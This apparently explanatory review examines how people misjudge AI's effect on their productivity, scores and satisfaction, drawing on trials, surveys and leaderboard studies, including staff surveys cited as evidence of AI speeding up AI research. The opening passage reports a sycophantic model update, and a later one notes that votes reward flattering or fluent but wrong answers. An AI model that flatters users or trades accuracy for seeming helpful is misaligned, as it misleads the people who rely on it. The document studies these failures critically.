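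Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. These were also opinions formed by talking to the model, but the testers' job was to compare its behavior with the company's written guidelines, which discourage sycophancy, while ordinary users only had to say whether they liked an answer. OpenAI followed the users' ratings and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let concerns like its testers' block a release even when users' ratings are good.

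## Judging one's own performance and time saved with AI

A writer can reread an AI-assisted draft to rate it, but she has much less evidence for estimating how much time AI saved her, because she did the job only once, with AI.

### Developers who thought they were faster

In a randomized trial at METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared experienced developers' estimates of their own speed with recorded times. Their paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, reports that AI slowed the developers down while they believed it was speeding them up. The tools dated from February to June 2025 and are long out of date. METR (2026) later wrote that developers were probably getting more of a speedup from the tools of early 2026, but its later trial can't show how much, because many developers declined to take part if it meant working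 without AI. The trial is still informative about how developers misjudge their own speed, though the slowdown it measured no longer applies.

The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each. When they were allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded how long each task took, including any changes that reviewers asked for. At the end of the study,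 they estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

Becker and colleagues calculated how much AI changed the average time per task, as a percentage of the time without AI, so −50% would mean half the time. They used the developers' own forecasts to adjust for each task's expected difficulty. The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a 100-minute task |
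|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Recorded result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers' forecast was 43 percentage points too optimistic. Doing the work moved their estimate by only 4 points.

The developers could easily have missed the slowdown. Each did about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and no task twice, so a task that took a long time with AI might have taken just as long without it. To notice a 19% difference, a developer would have had to compare the average times of two groups of about eight tasks, when some tasks took minutes and others took hours. Few people do that in their heads, and the developers had no obvious reason to question what they already believed about AI.

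The developers also recorded their own times, but noting that a bug took 90 minutes to fix is much easier than judging how long it would have taken under other conditions. These records could still be biased differently with and without AI. If developers lost track of time while waiting for the AI, for example, the true slowdown would be larger than 19%. Most of them also recorded their screens, which let the researchers check whether they had followed the rules. The trial therefore suggests that people's records of their work can be useful even when their estimates of how long it would have taken otherwise are not.

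The trial had a small sample of 16 developers, who knew their projects unusually well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, including flaws in their own design. They found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't settle the other ten. They stress that AI could still help in other settings. The trial also doesn't isolate the IKEA effect, because the developers estimated time rather than the value of what they had made.

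### Small tasks that seem quicker with AI

*The efficiency-gain illusion* reports a similar misjudgment on much smaller jobs. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 people in total. They wrote 24 tasks that people can do alone in under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. Half the tasks were easier and half were harder. In the second study, one group predicted how much time and mental effort the tasks would take, with and without an AI chatbot. Other people then did four tasks each, either alone or with the chatbot.

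| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort (1–7) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Reported effort (1–7) | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds is small enough to be chance, and on the easier tasks participants took 10 seconds longer with AI. They predicted well how long they would need alone, but predicted only half the time they actually needed with AI. They spent most of that time writing the prompt (49 seconds on average) and dealing with the answer (38 seconds). People may think of the AI's speed and forget the time they spend using it. In contrast, participants predicted that human help would save only about 11 seconds.

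The people who made the predictions did not do the tasks, so the study shows that people in general expect too much of AI on small tasks, but not that they misjudge their own past work. The third study comes closer to testing that. Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do two alone, then let everyone choose how to do two easy ones. Those who had just used AI chose it again 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less inclined to agree that the easy tasks would be quicker without AI. A little experience made their judgment worse, so unfamiliarity with chatbots can't be the whole explanation.

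People may be judging time by effort. In the second study, tasks done with AI felt clearly easier although they took almost as long, and people may well remember easier tasks as shorter. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and their first study doesn't fit it well. In that study, people could choose whether to use AI, and those who did reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99). But people may have turned to AI on the tasks they found hardest, so that comparison is weak evidence of how AI changes effort.

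The first study also casts doubt on people's reports of how much they use AI. One group predicted using it on 33% of the tasks, while another group that had a chatbot available used it on 47%. For five of the tasks, about 2% of people on average predicted using AI, but between 21% and 54% used it. Companies often ask staff how much of their work involves AI, and the answers may underestimate small uses that people hardly notice.

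These results don't carry over to long tasks. When a job takes a minute, typing the request can take more time than the AI saves, but that time hardly matters if an AI agent then works alone for an hour. The 7.5 seconds is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how much time AI saves a programmer in a week.

### Scores on a reasoning test

People can also overestimate how well they did. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues that used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In the first, 246 people answered 20 questions and had to consult ChatGPT at least once per question. They scored about 13 on average, some three points higher than people who had taken the same test without AI. They guessed that they had scored about 17, an overestimate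 larger than their gain from using AI.

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 452 people to work with or without AI and offered a bonus to anyone whose estimate matched their actual score. The group with AI again scored higher and again overestimated its score. The bonus makes boasting or careless guessing a less likely explanation for the overestimates.

In the group without AI, the weakest performers overestimated themselves the most, a common finding known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. In the group with AI, strong and weak performers overestimated by similar amounts, which shows that overconfidence had spread to people who would normally have judged themselves fairly well. Dolan does not give the average error of the group without AI, so the article doesn't establish that AI made people more overconfident overall.

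People also felt about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, so they could not have used their doubts to choose which answers to check. Most pasted the question into ChatGPT and accepted what came back. ChatGPT working alone scored higher than the people using it, because they sometimes accepted its mistakes and sometimes overruled it when it was right. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

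How far off people's estimates of their scores are will depend on the model. If users mostly trust a fluent answer, they might guess 17 out of 20 with a weak model or a strong one, and the guess would be nearly right for a model that gets 17. Researchers therefore can't take the four-point overestimate found with one version of ChatGPT and subtract it from the scores people report with a newer one. The participants also had to use the AI on every question, and people who choose when to consult it may judge themselves differently.

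*Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, by Reich and Teeny, reports 11 experiments in which 6,801 people saw jokes, stories, poems or pictures labeled as made by either an AI or a person. The work was the same under both labels, but people who thought an AI had made it felt more confident in their own ability at the same activity and were more willing to try it. Reich and Teeny think this happens because people see AI as a weak rival in creative work. The effect was smaller for factual tasks, where people think AI is at least as good as they are.

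This confidence could lead to the opposite mistake from the one the developers in METR's study made. A writer who assumes she would have written a better poem than the AI would underestimate how much it helped her. Reich and Teeny did not study people working with AI, so this is a guess, but people may not always exaggerate AI's help.

### Comparing self-reports with measurements across studies

METR knows of only one study, the trial by Becker and colleagues, that collected survey answers and field-experiment results from the same people on the same measure. For a wider view, reviewers have to compare studies that asked people about their productivity with separate studies that measured it.

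Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants. They classified each result from the 27 papers that dealt explicitly with productivity as favoring AI, going against it, neutral or mixed. Of 90 results based on developers' perceptions, 71% favored AI, 7% went against it, and 17% were neutral. Of 77 results based on objective measures, 55% favored AI, 14% went against it, and 30% were neutral.

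The gap is in the direction the trial would suggest, but it is weaker evidence. Wittig and colleagues counted the direction of each result but not its size, so a gain of 2% counts as much as a gain of 50%. Many results also came from the same papers, which makes the statistical test unreliable, and the reviewers call it exploratory. Most of the objective results still favored AI.

Part of the gap may come from how the questionnaires are worded. Wittig and colleagues give the example of asking developers whether they agree that AI improved their productivity. A developer who disagrees may mean that it made no difference or that it slowed her down, and the researcher can't tell which. A survey full of such items will show few losses even if everyone answers accurately.

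Five of the eight results on how developers assessed the AI itself were negative, mostly because of wrong or invented answers. But a developer can complain about an assistant's mistakes and still believe it saves her time, so her criticism doesn't show that her estimate of the time saved is accurate.

In *Vibe Coding*, a non-systematic review, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) place self-reported and vendors' figures at the top of the range and independent measurements at the bottom, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of 50%, while METR's developers took 19% longer with AI. Because both groups used models from 2025, Michels and colleagues conclude that the method of measurement alone explains the difference.

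The review's comparison of Anthropic's staff with METR's developers doesn't establish overestimation, because the two groups were different people doing different work on different code. Anthropic's staff could give AI the tasks it was good at, while METR's developers were given AI on tasks chosen at random. The review also appears to count METR's later trial as another slowdown, although METR reported some evidence of a speedup. The comparison within Becker and colleagues' METR trial is much better evidence of overestimation because it covers the same people and the same tasks.

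### Speed and value

Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up someone's work may overstate how much value it adds. In a 2026 survey, METR asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimates for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three differently worded questions.

Suppose a researcher used to spend her whole 40-hour week on data analysis. With AI, she finishes the same analysis in 30 hours and uses the other 10 to make four dashboards, each of which would have taken 20 hours by hand. Her week's output would have taken 40 + 80 = 120 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report that she works 3 times as fast. But she would never have spent 80 hours on dashboards. If each one is worth about as much to her project as four hours of analysis, she produced the equivalent of 40 + 16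 = 56 hours of her old work, and AI made her week 1.4 times as valuable.

Her speedup can be calculated in two ways. On the analysis, which she would have done anyway, she was only 40/30 = 1.3 times as fast. The figure of 3 comes from counting everything she did once she had AI. METR suspects that people who answer surveys at Anthropic tend to count in the second way, which inflates their answers. A measure of speed could also understate the benefit of AI, because it would miss any important work that she couldn't have done at all without it.

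METR found that people also struggle to estimate value. One question asked how many months respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. A third asked for a fraction that should have been close to the inverse of the first answer, but the two sets of answers didn't match well. The spread from 1.4 to 2 times is therefore partly due to wording. When respondents answered the same question for different dates, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

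METR had several reasons to think the largest answers were too high. Its researchers looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. They could inspect public work by two of them and were confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others made claims that didn't fit the researchers' sense of what AI agents could do. A fifth did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two had given too little information to judge. METR admits that such checks leave a lot of room for the researchers' own bias.

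METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup. The researchers lean toward thinking that their colleagues knew about the 2025 trial and had corrected their estimates toward the truth. The staff may instead have corrected too far, or AI may help less with their kind of work. They also knew the trial's result, so they could have given lower answers because they thought those were expected, an effect known as demand characteristics. The survey can't separate these explanations.

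The sample was not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, while its staff and their contacts responded much more often. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each. Heavier users of AI reported larger gains, perhaps because they get more out of it or because people who believe in AI use it more.

METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. This suggests they value the tools, but nobody had to pay. METR suggests that a future survey should actually take away some people's AI access for a month, with a known probability. People would then have a reason to answer honestly, as participants did when they bid on storage boxes in Norton and colleagues' study. Employees' answers would still be hard to interpret, since most of the value of their work goes to their employer.

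METR mainly advises AI companies to define the question carefully, in terms of value rather than speed, and to survey enough people. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers about the staff instead of relying only on self-reports. Managers are closer to decisions about what AI is worth paying for, and they haven't spent the day working with it. But a manager who argued for buying the tool has a stake in the answer, and one who mostly sees finished work may not know how long it took. METR recommends this as a promising idea but hasn't tested whether managers are more accurate.

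### Staff surveys as evidence about AI research

The accuracy of these estimates matters for AI safety because AI companies have used them to judge how much their models speed up AI research. If models make research much faster, more capable models could arrive before anyone has worked out how to make them safe. Anthropic has reported staff surveys in its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks at release.

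| Anthropic's survey | Who answered | Reported gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 system card (2025) | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| Engineers and researchers (2025) | 132 staff | About 1.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 system card (2026) | 16 staff | Mean 2.5x, from 1.3x to 8x |
| Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026) | 130 people, in a Slack poll | About 4x |

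In a small survey, one enthusiastic answer can raise the mean substantially. The staff who assessed Opus 4.6 reported gains from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. If all 16 gave a figure and only one said 700%, the mean without that answer would be about 115%. The Opus 4.5 survey was evidently skewed in the same way, since its mean was well above its median. The Mythos Preview poll had 130 answers, so one extreme answer would affect its result less, but a bias shared by the respondents could still distort it.

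The survey of 132 engineers and researchers hints at why the gains may be overstated. Anthropic found that 8.6% of tasks in Claude Code, its coding tool, were small improvements, such as tidying up code, that staff said they would normally have put off. Like the researcher's dashboards, these tasks count fully toward speed but add much less value. Anthropic distributed the survey through internal channels and by contacting employees directly, so staff who were most enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to answer.

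Inflated answers would make a model look more dangerous than it is, and if everybody knows that staff exaggerate, they would also make a report of a real acceleration easy to dismiss. Hjalmar Wijk, in a post quoted by the forum user wunan, suspected that the Opus 4.5 figures were inflated, but also pointed out that Anthropic had given very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration. Both points can be right, and readers can't use a survey that nobody trusts to decide which one matters more.

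Surveys can also make a model look safer than it is. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's risk assessment relied mainly on asking staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR (2026) objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do a researcher's whole job, so a unanimous "no" would be little evidence of how much the model speeds up research. METR also thought the questions were too coarse, and cited its earlier work on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

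Redwood Research has called for an outside organization to survey or interview AI companies' employees, managers and leaders, ideally in the same way at each company. The proposal prioritizes employees who understand exactly what the different productivity measures mean over a representative sample. These employees would be less likely to confuse speed with value, but people who have thought hard about AI's effect on research probably already have strong views on it. A survey could include both groups and report their answers separately.

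Anthropic has since put more weight on other evidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a section on internal measures of acceleration whose headings don't mention a staff survey. The company judged that the model's effect on the pace of its research was in line with current trends. Work records are one alternative to asking people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson as AI agents spread, and that the same employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. These figures don't depend on memory, but they measure output, and employees can't read everything their agents produce.

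Estimating research progress from output also requires assumptions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, explains that this doesn't mean they did 8 times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa still calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what researchers get done, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

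In 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (summarized in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It used surveys, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied computing power, staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

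A doubled pace of improvement is not the same as doubled output per employee, so it neither confirms nor refutes the staff's estimates. It does show that a company can be speeding up considerably even if its employees exaggerate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

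## When self-ratings can and cannot be used to compare AI systems

If people inflated their self-ratings by the same amount for every tool, the ratings would still show which tool was better. Comparisons go wrong when people inflate their ratings more for one option than for the other, and working with AI changes several of the things that make people inflate them.

### Why the bias may not cancel

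A self-rating has three parts:

*R* = *Q* + *B* + *E*

*R* is the rating, and *Q* is the quality of the output, meaning the average score that a large number of competent people with no stake in it would give on the same scale. *B* is the rater's bias, and *E* is random error. Suppose a researcher compares work that people did alone (condition 1) with work they did with AI (condition 2). The difference between the ratings is

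*R*₂ − *R*₁ = (*Q*₂ − *Q*₁) + (*B*₂ − *B*₁) + (*E*₂ − *E*₁)

The last bracket shrinks to almost zero in a large sample, but the bracket with the biases doesn't. If the bias is equal in both conditions, that bracket is zero, and the ratings give the true difference in quality even if every rating is much too high. Otherwise, the comparison is off by the difference between the two biases.

Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. It makes the two groups alike at the start, but they then work in different ways and become attached to the results to different degrees. Asking the same person to rate both pieces of work removes the difference between generous and strict raters, but she can still be prouder of one piece than the other.

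The table gives two invented examples on a seven-point scale. The maker's premium is the number of extra points people give an output because they made it.

| Invented example | True quality | Maker's premium | Average self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Writing with AI | 5.5 | 0.3 | 5.8 |
| Tool that needs one prompt | 5.6 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Tool that needs an hour of steering | 5.2 | 0.9 | 6.1 |

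In the first example, AI improves the writing by 0.5 points, but ratings fall by 0.2 because people feel less attached to the result. If the researcher has 1,000 people in each condition and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, this fall is about three times its standard error, so she could report with confidence that AI had made the writing worse. Ratings would rise only if AI improved the writing by more than 0.7 points, the amount by which weaker attachment lowers them.

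In the second example, both tools use AI. Outsiders would prefer the output of the tool that needs one prompt, but users rate the other tool's output 0.3 points higher because they spent an hour on it. A company that chose between the tools by asking its users would get worse documents and pay for the extra hour.

Some evidence suggests that users could overrate an AI system because it makes them do more work. In the trial by Nemeth and Czuprak, people who helped make a text with ChatGPT were more satisfied with ChatGPT itself. But nobody seems to have compared an easy tool with a laborious one and checked the users' ratings against those of outsiders. Extra work could also have the opposite effect, since someone who is fed up after an hour of corrections may rate a document lower than it deserves.

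The maker's premium is only one part of *B*. People may also rate work higher because it was easy, because they expected the tool to be good (as in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues), or because they want to please whoever is asking. AI can lower the premium and raise the others. Suppose that in the first example the ease of working with AI adds 0.6 points. The self-rating for writing with AI becomes 6.4, which is 0.4 above the rating for writing alone and, by accident, close to the true difference of 0.5. Because AI can change the parts of *B* in opposite directions, researchers can't correct self-ratings by subtracting a standard amount for the IKEA effect.

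Real data have the same ambiguity. In a study by Carson and colleagues, people rated the quality of their AI-assisted work almost half a point below that of their unaided work, but nobody else rated either. A smaller premium for AI-assisted work could account for all, part or none of the gap.

Self-ratings are more useful for comparing AI systems when the gap between them is large. Pelled's corrected estimate of the IKEA effect is about half a point on a typical seven-point scale. Attachment alone is therefore unlikely to explain why users rate one tool two points above another, but it could easily explain a gap of 0.2.

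### A second person rates the same output

Researchers can measure the bias by having someone who did not make an output rate it too. Because both people rate the same output, its quality cancels out, and the average gap between their ratings is the maker's bias minus the outsider's. Norton and colleagues did this with origami, and makers bid 18 cents more than strangers for the same frogs and cranes.

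Researchers need to measure this gap in both conditions to find out whether a bias distorts a comparison. The next table continues the invented example of writing with and without AI.

| Invented ratings | Writing alone | Writing with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | 6.0 | 5.8 | −0.2 |
| Blind outsiders, who are 0.4 points too harsh | 4.6 | 5.1 | +0.5 |
| Gap between makers and blind outsiders | 1.4 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
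| Outsiders who see an "AI" label and take off another 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |

The blind outsiders are biased too, since they rate everything 0.4 points too low. This makes the makers' premium look like 1.4 points without AI and 0.7 with it, when it is really 1.0 and 0.3. But because the outsiders are equally harsh on both kinds of writing, their ratings still give the true improvement of 0.5, and the measured premium still falls by the correct 0.7 points when makers use AI.

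The design fails when outsiders rate one condition more harshly. In the last row, they know which texts involved AI and mark them down, as people did with labeled artworks in Bellaiche's experiments, so their ratings show no improvement. A researcher who trusted those ratings would conclude that makers overrated their unaided work by only 0.2 points more than their AI-assisted work, when the true figure is 0.7. Removing the label helps, but outsiders may still recognize AI writing by its style.

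Outsiders may also know too little to rate an output accurately. The writer of an email knows whether it describes last week's meeting accurately, but a stranger doesn't. If the AI got the meeting wrong, the stranger might rate the email higher than it deserves, and the gap between their ratings would then understate how much the writer overrates it. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally test language models, two people comparing answers to ordinary prompts chose the same overall winner about 94% of the time. The few prompts personalized for a particular user gave results too noisy to interpret. For these prompts, people had to read longer answers, keep track of more requirements, and judge on behalf of someone whose preferences they might not share.

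A suitable second rater is someone who understands the task but had no part in the output, such as the recipient if the output is an email. Participants can also rate each other's work, much as the pairs in Norton and colleagues' Lego experiment bid on each other's sets. Everyone then knows the task equally well, though people may be harsh about work that competes with their own.

Makers and outside raters also have to answer the same question. Zhang and colleagues asked writers how satisfied they were, but asked outside raters about features such as coherence. A writer can be satisfied with a text she knows is average, so the difference between these ratings can't measure the writers' bias.

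### Users, outsiders and test scores

Several studies have compared users' opinions of an AI system with outsiders' judgments or test results. An early and unusually broad one, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), compared four language models on five tasks. Three were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and the fourth was AI21 Labs' Jumbo. All four are long obsolete, but the study still shows how users' opinions of a model can differ from other measures.

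In one task, 350 online workers spent about half an hour on one of five crossword puzzles while chatting with one of the models. They then rated the model from 1 to 5.

| Model | Helpfulness | Ease of use | Letters correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 3.14 | 4.35 | 63% |
| TextBabbage | 2.27 | 3.78 | 47% |
| Jumbo | 2.20 | 3.08 | 56% |
| Davinci | 1.92 | 3.32 | 55% |

Users rated TextDavinci the most helpful on every puzzle, but people using it got significantly more letters right on only one of the five and did significantly worse on another. TextBabbage came second on helpfulness and last on accuracy. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people mistook both models' fluent wrong answers for help. TextBabbage, for example, told a user that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup.

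The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. TextDavinci was best on both measures with all the puzzles combined. TextBabbage's last place in accuracy could be chance, since it was significantly less accurate only than TextDavinci. Each combination of model and puzzle also had only about 17 people, too few to detect modest improvements on a single crossword. Most clearly, users saw large differences in helpfulness, about a point out of five, where the differences in accuracy were small or uncertain.

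Users' ratings were a better guide on a multiple-choice quiz. People answered 69% of the questions correctly with TextDavinci and 48% to 54% with the other three models, and they rated TextDavinci clearly the most helpful. So users identified the best model when it was far ahead. Their ranking of the other three did not match the ranking by accuracy, but those three were too close in accuracy for the mismatch to mean much.

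Users and outsiders also disagreed about summaries. The 39 people who corrected the models' summaries of news articles found TextDavinci the most helpful and changed its summaries the least. Outside raters judged 89% of TextBabbage's uncorrected summaries consistent with the article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage mostly copied long passages from the article, which makes a summary accurate but not necessarily a good starting point for an editor. Both groups could be right, because the outsiders judged the summaries while the users judged how much the model helped them. The users also ranked the models by how much editing they had needed, and their ranking matched the recorded edits.

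In the same study, 32 people wrote metaphors with the models' help. Users were most satisfied with the sentences they wrote with TextDavinci, while outside raters preferred those written with Davinci. This comparison bears most directly on whether people overrate work they helped make. However, none of the differences between models was statistically significant for either group, so it is weak evidence that users and raters disagree.

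*KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) mainly aimed to build simulated users, but it also recorded 705 conversations between real people and AI assistants to check the simulation. In about half of these, people tried to learn how to solve a competition mathematics problem. Some used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, and others used a single model that followed three different teaching styles. They took a test before and after each conversation and rated the quality of the interaction from 1 to 10. The learning score is the share of the available improvement that a person achieved, so someone who goes from 4 to 7 on a 10-point test scores 3/6 = 0.5.

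Among 123 people, those who gave higher ratings tended to learn less (correlation −0.27). People who already knew a lot had little left to learn and gave higher ratings, which could produce a negative correlation by itself. But the correlation was also negative among beginners (−0.21, which could be chance) and people with intermediate knowledge (−0.36).

Lee, Jin and colleagues conclude that such ratings can't be used to measure what people learn. That seems right, but the result doesn't show that users prefer worse tutors, because the study compared users, not assistants. Most people learned very little, with average learning scores between −0.15 and 0.17 in every group, so much of the variation was probably noise. Participants also didn't rate how much they had learned. Someone may reasonably give a high rating to a pleasant conversation that quickly gave her the answer, even though a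 tutor who made her work for it might have taught her more.

### Leaderboards where people vote on their own prompts

Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank models by the votes of people who played a small part in producing the answers. A visitor to Chatbot Arena writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. She can continue the conversation with both models before voting for one, calling it a tie, or saying that both are bad. The site names the models only after she votes.

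The IKEA effect shouldn't distort these rankings much. A visitor may be attached to her prompt, but both answers respond to it, so any boost this gives them applies to both and cancels out. Hiding the names also prevents her from voting based on a model's reputation. If she writes follow-up questions, she puts the same effort into both conversations. The bias would not cancel out if she worked with two AI agents separately for an hour each and had to correct one ten times and the other twice.

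Researchers have tested users' votes by showing the same pairs of answers to experts who had not written the prompts. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the experts judged the answers blind and checked facts with a search engine. They chose the same winner as the voter in 73% to 83% of cases, while two experts agreed in 79% to 90%. The paper attributes most of the difference to voters' mistakes and to factual errors that voters missed. *VisionArena* (2024), a similar site for questions about images, reports 72% agreement between voters and experts and 77% among experts, excluding ties. The experts' votes also ranked the models much as the public votes did, with a correlation of 0.87.

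These figures suggest that writing the prompt does little to distort people's votes. But the experts may share some of the voters' tastes, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. The voters' mistakes also may not cancel out. If voters overlook factual errors, they favor whichever model makes more of those errors in confident prose.

An answer can gain votes through length, formatting or flattery, and all of these vary between models. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which examines the French leaderboard Compar:IA, reports that longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win. Some models that use a lot of formatting, such as Mistral's mistral-large-2512, drop in the ranking after it is statistically adjusted for length and formatting. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate, because a longer answer may win by being more complete, in which case the adjustment removes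 a real difference in quality. *What Wins a Vote?* recommends publishing both rankings, since the difference between them shows how much a model's position depends on length and formatting. It also recommends experiments that randomly change the formatting of otherwise identical answers, which would hold quality constant, as the identical-output design does.

Voters may also care about different things than leaderboard readers do. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that preference votes reward answers that seem helpful and put much weaker pressure on models to be factually correct, honest or safe. Companies can also distort the results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that Chatbot Arena told companies when testing of their models began and under which alias, which could make it easier to manipulate the votes. Blind voting keeps a model's reputation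 from influencing votes only if voters can't tell which model is which.

Votes are a much better guide to which of two models people prefer than to whether a model is getting better or worse over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million blind Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It included only models that could not change during that time, such as dated versions that a company had promised not to update. When the same two models were compared repeatedly, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, averaging 17% over the whole period. The share rose for each of 14 pairs with many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

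The models were the same, so either the voters or their prompts had changed. Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address and found the rise within the same voters over time, even after controlling for the prompts' language, type and difficulty. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first vote. The data did not include the text of the prompts, so the prompts may have become harder in ways the controls missed. Still, the most likely explanation is that people had got used to better AI.

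The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change in 2024, the period with the most data. In the notation above, the bias changed over time but was the same for both answers, so it cancelled out of the comparison. It still affected verdicts that both answers were bad, because those depend on the voter's own standard. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%), so their standards had risen as the models improved.

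A company that asks its staff each year how satisfied they are with their AI assistant could be misled in the same way. Satisfaction may fall even though the assistant hasn't changed, or stay flat even though it has improved a lot. Chen and colleagues corrected for changes in raters' harshness by estimating each month's shift from votes on other models and subtracting it. This cut the average monthly rise in "both bad" votes for an unchanged model from 1.4 points to 0.2. A company could similarly keep an old version of its assistant and ask people to rate it alongside the new one.

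### When the feeling is what matters

If a researcher wants to know how satisfied people are, or whether a text feels like theirs, the maker's premium belongs in the measurement. When a writer is happier with a poem because she wrote it herself, that extra happiness is real. In the formula, *Q* is now the feeling itself, and *B* includes only errors in reporting it, such as those caused by politeness toward the researcher. Even an outsider who rates the poem's quality more accurately knows less about how the writer feels.

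Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, tested how well outsiders can judge another person's experience of a chatbot. They used 1,920 conversations in which people had acted out a happy or unhappy situation with one of four chatbots, then rated the chatbot's empathy, politeness and likability, and the conversation overall. Three outsiders read each conversation and answered the same questions.

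The outsiders hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their ratings correlated at only 0.32 with the participants' ratings. The participants' ratings differed between chatbots and also depended on whether the situation was happy or unhappy, but the outsiders' ratings clearly distinguished only one chatbot from the rest. GPT-4, used as a judge, came closer to the participants' ratings, with a correlation of 0.58.

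Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that outsiders' ratings can't replace those of the people who had the conversation. Their evidence for this is good for single conversations, but the outsiders' average ratings for each chatbot correlated at 0.97 with the participants'. That figure rests on only eight averages, and the correlation between the rankings was lower, at 0.61. Outsiders may still be able to tell which chatbot people generally liked, even if they can't tell how a particular person felt. The participants were also acting, so they were partly imagining how someone else would have felt.

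Feeling supported is different from getting good support. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), ordinary people rated a model's answers to requests for emotional support, which it wrote in its default style, as a friend, or as a therapist. The styles differed substantially in how often the answers endorsed what the person had said or offered another way of seeing it, but the raters found all three about equally helpful, with averages between 2.73 and 2.87. These ratings are a reliable measure of whether people like the answers, but they don't show whether one style might reinforce a harmful belief more often than another.

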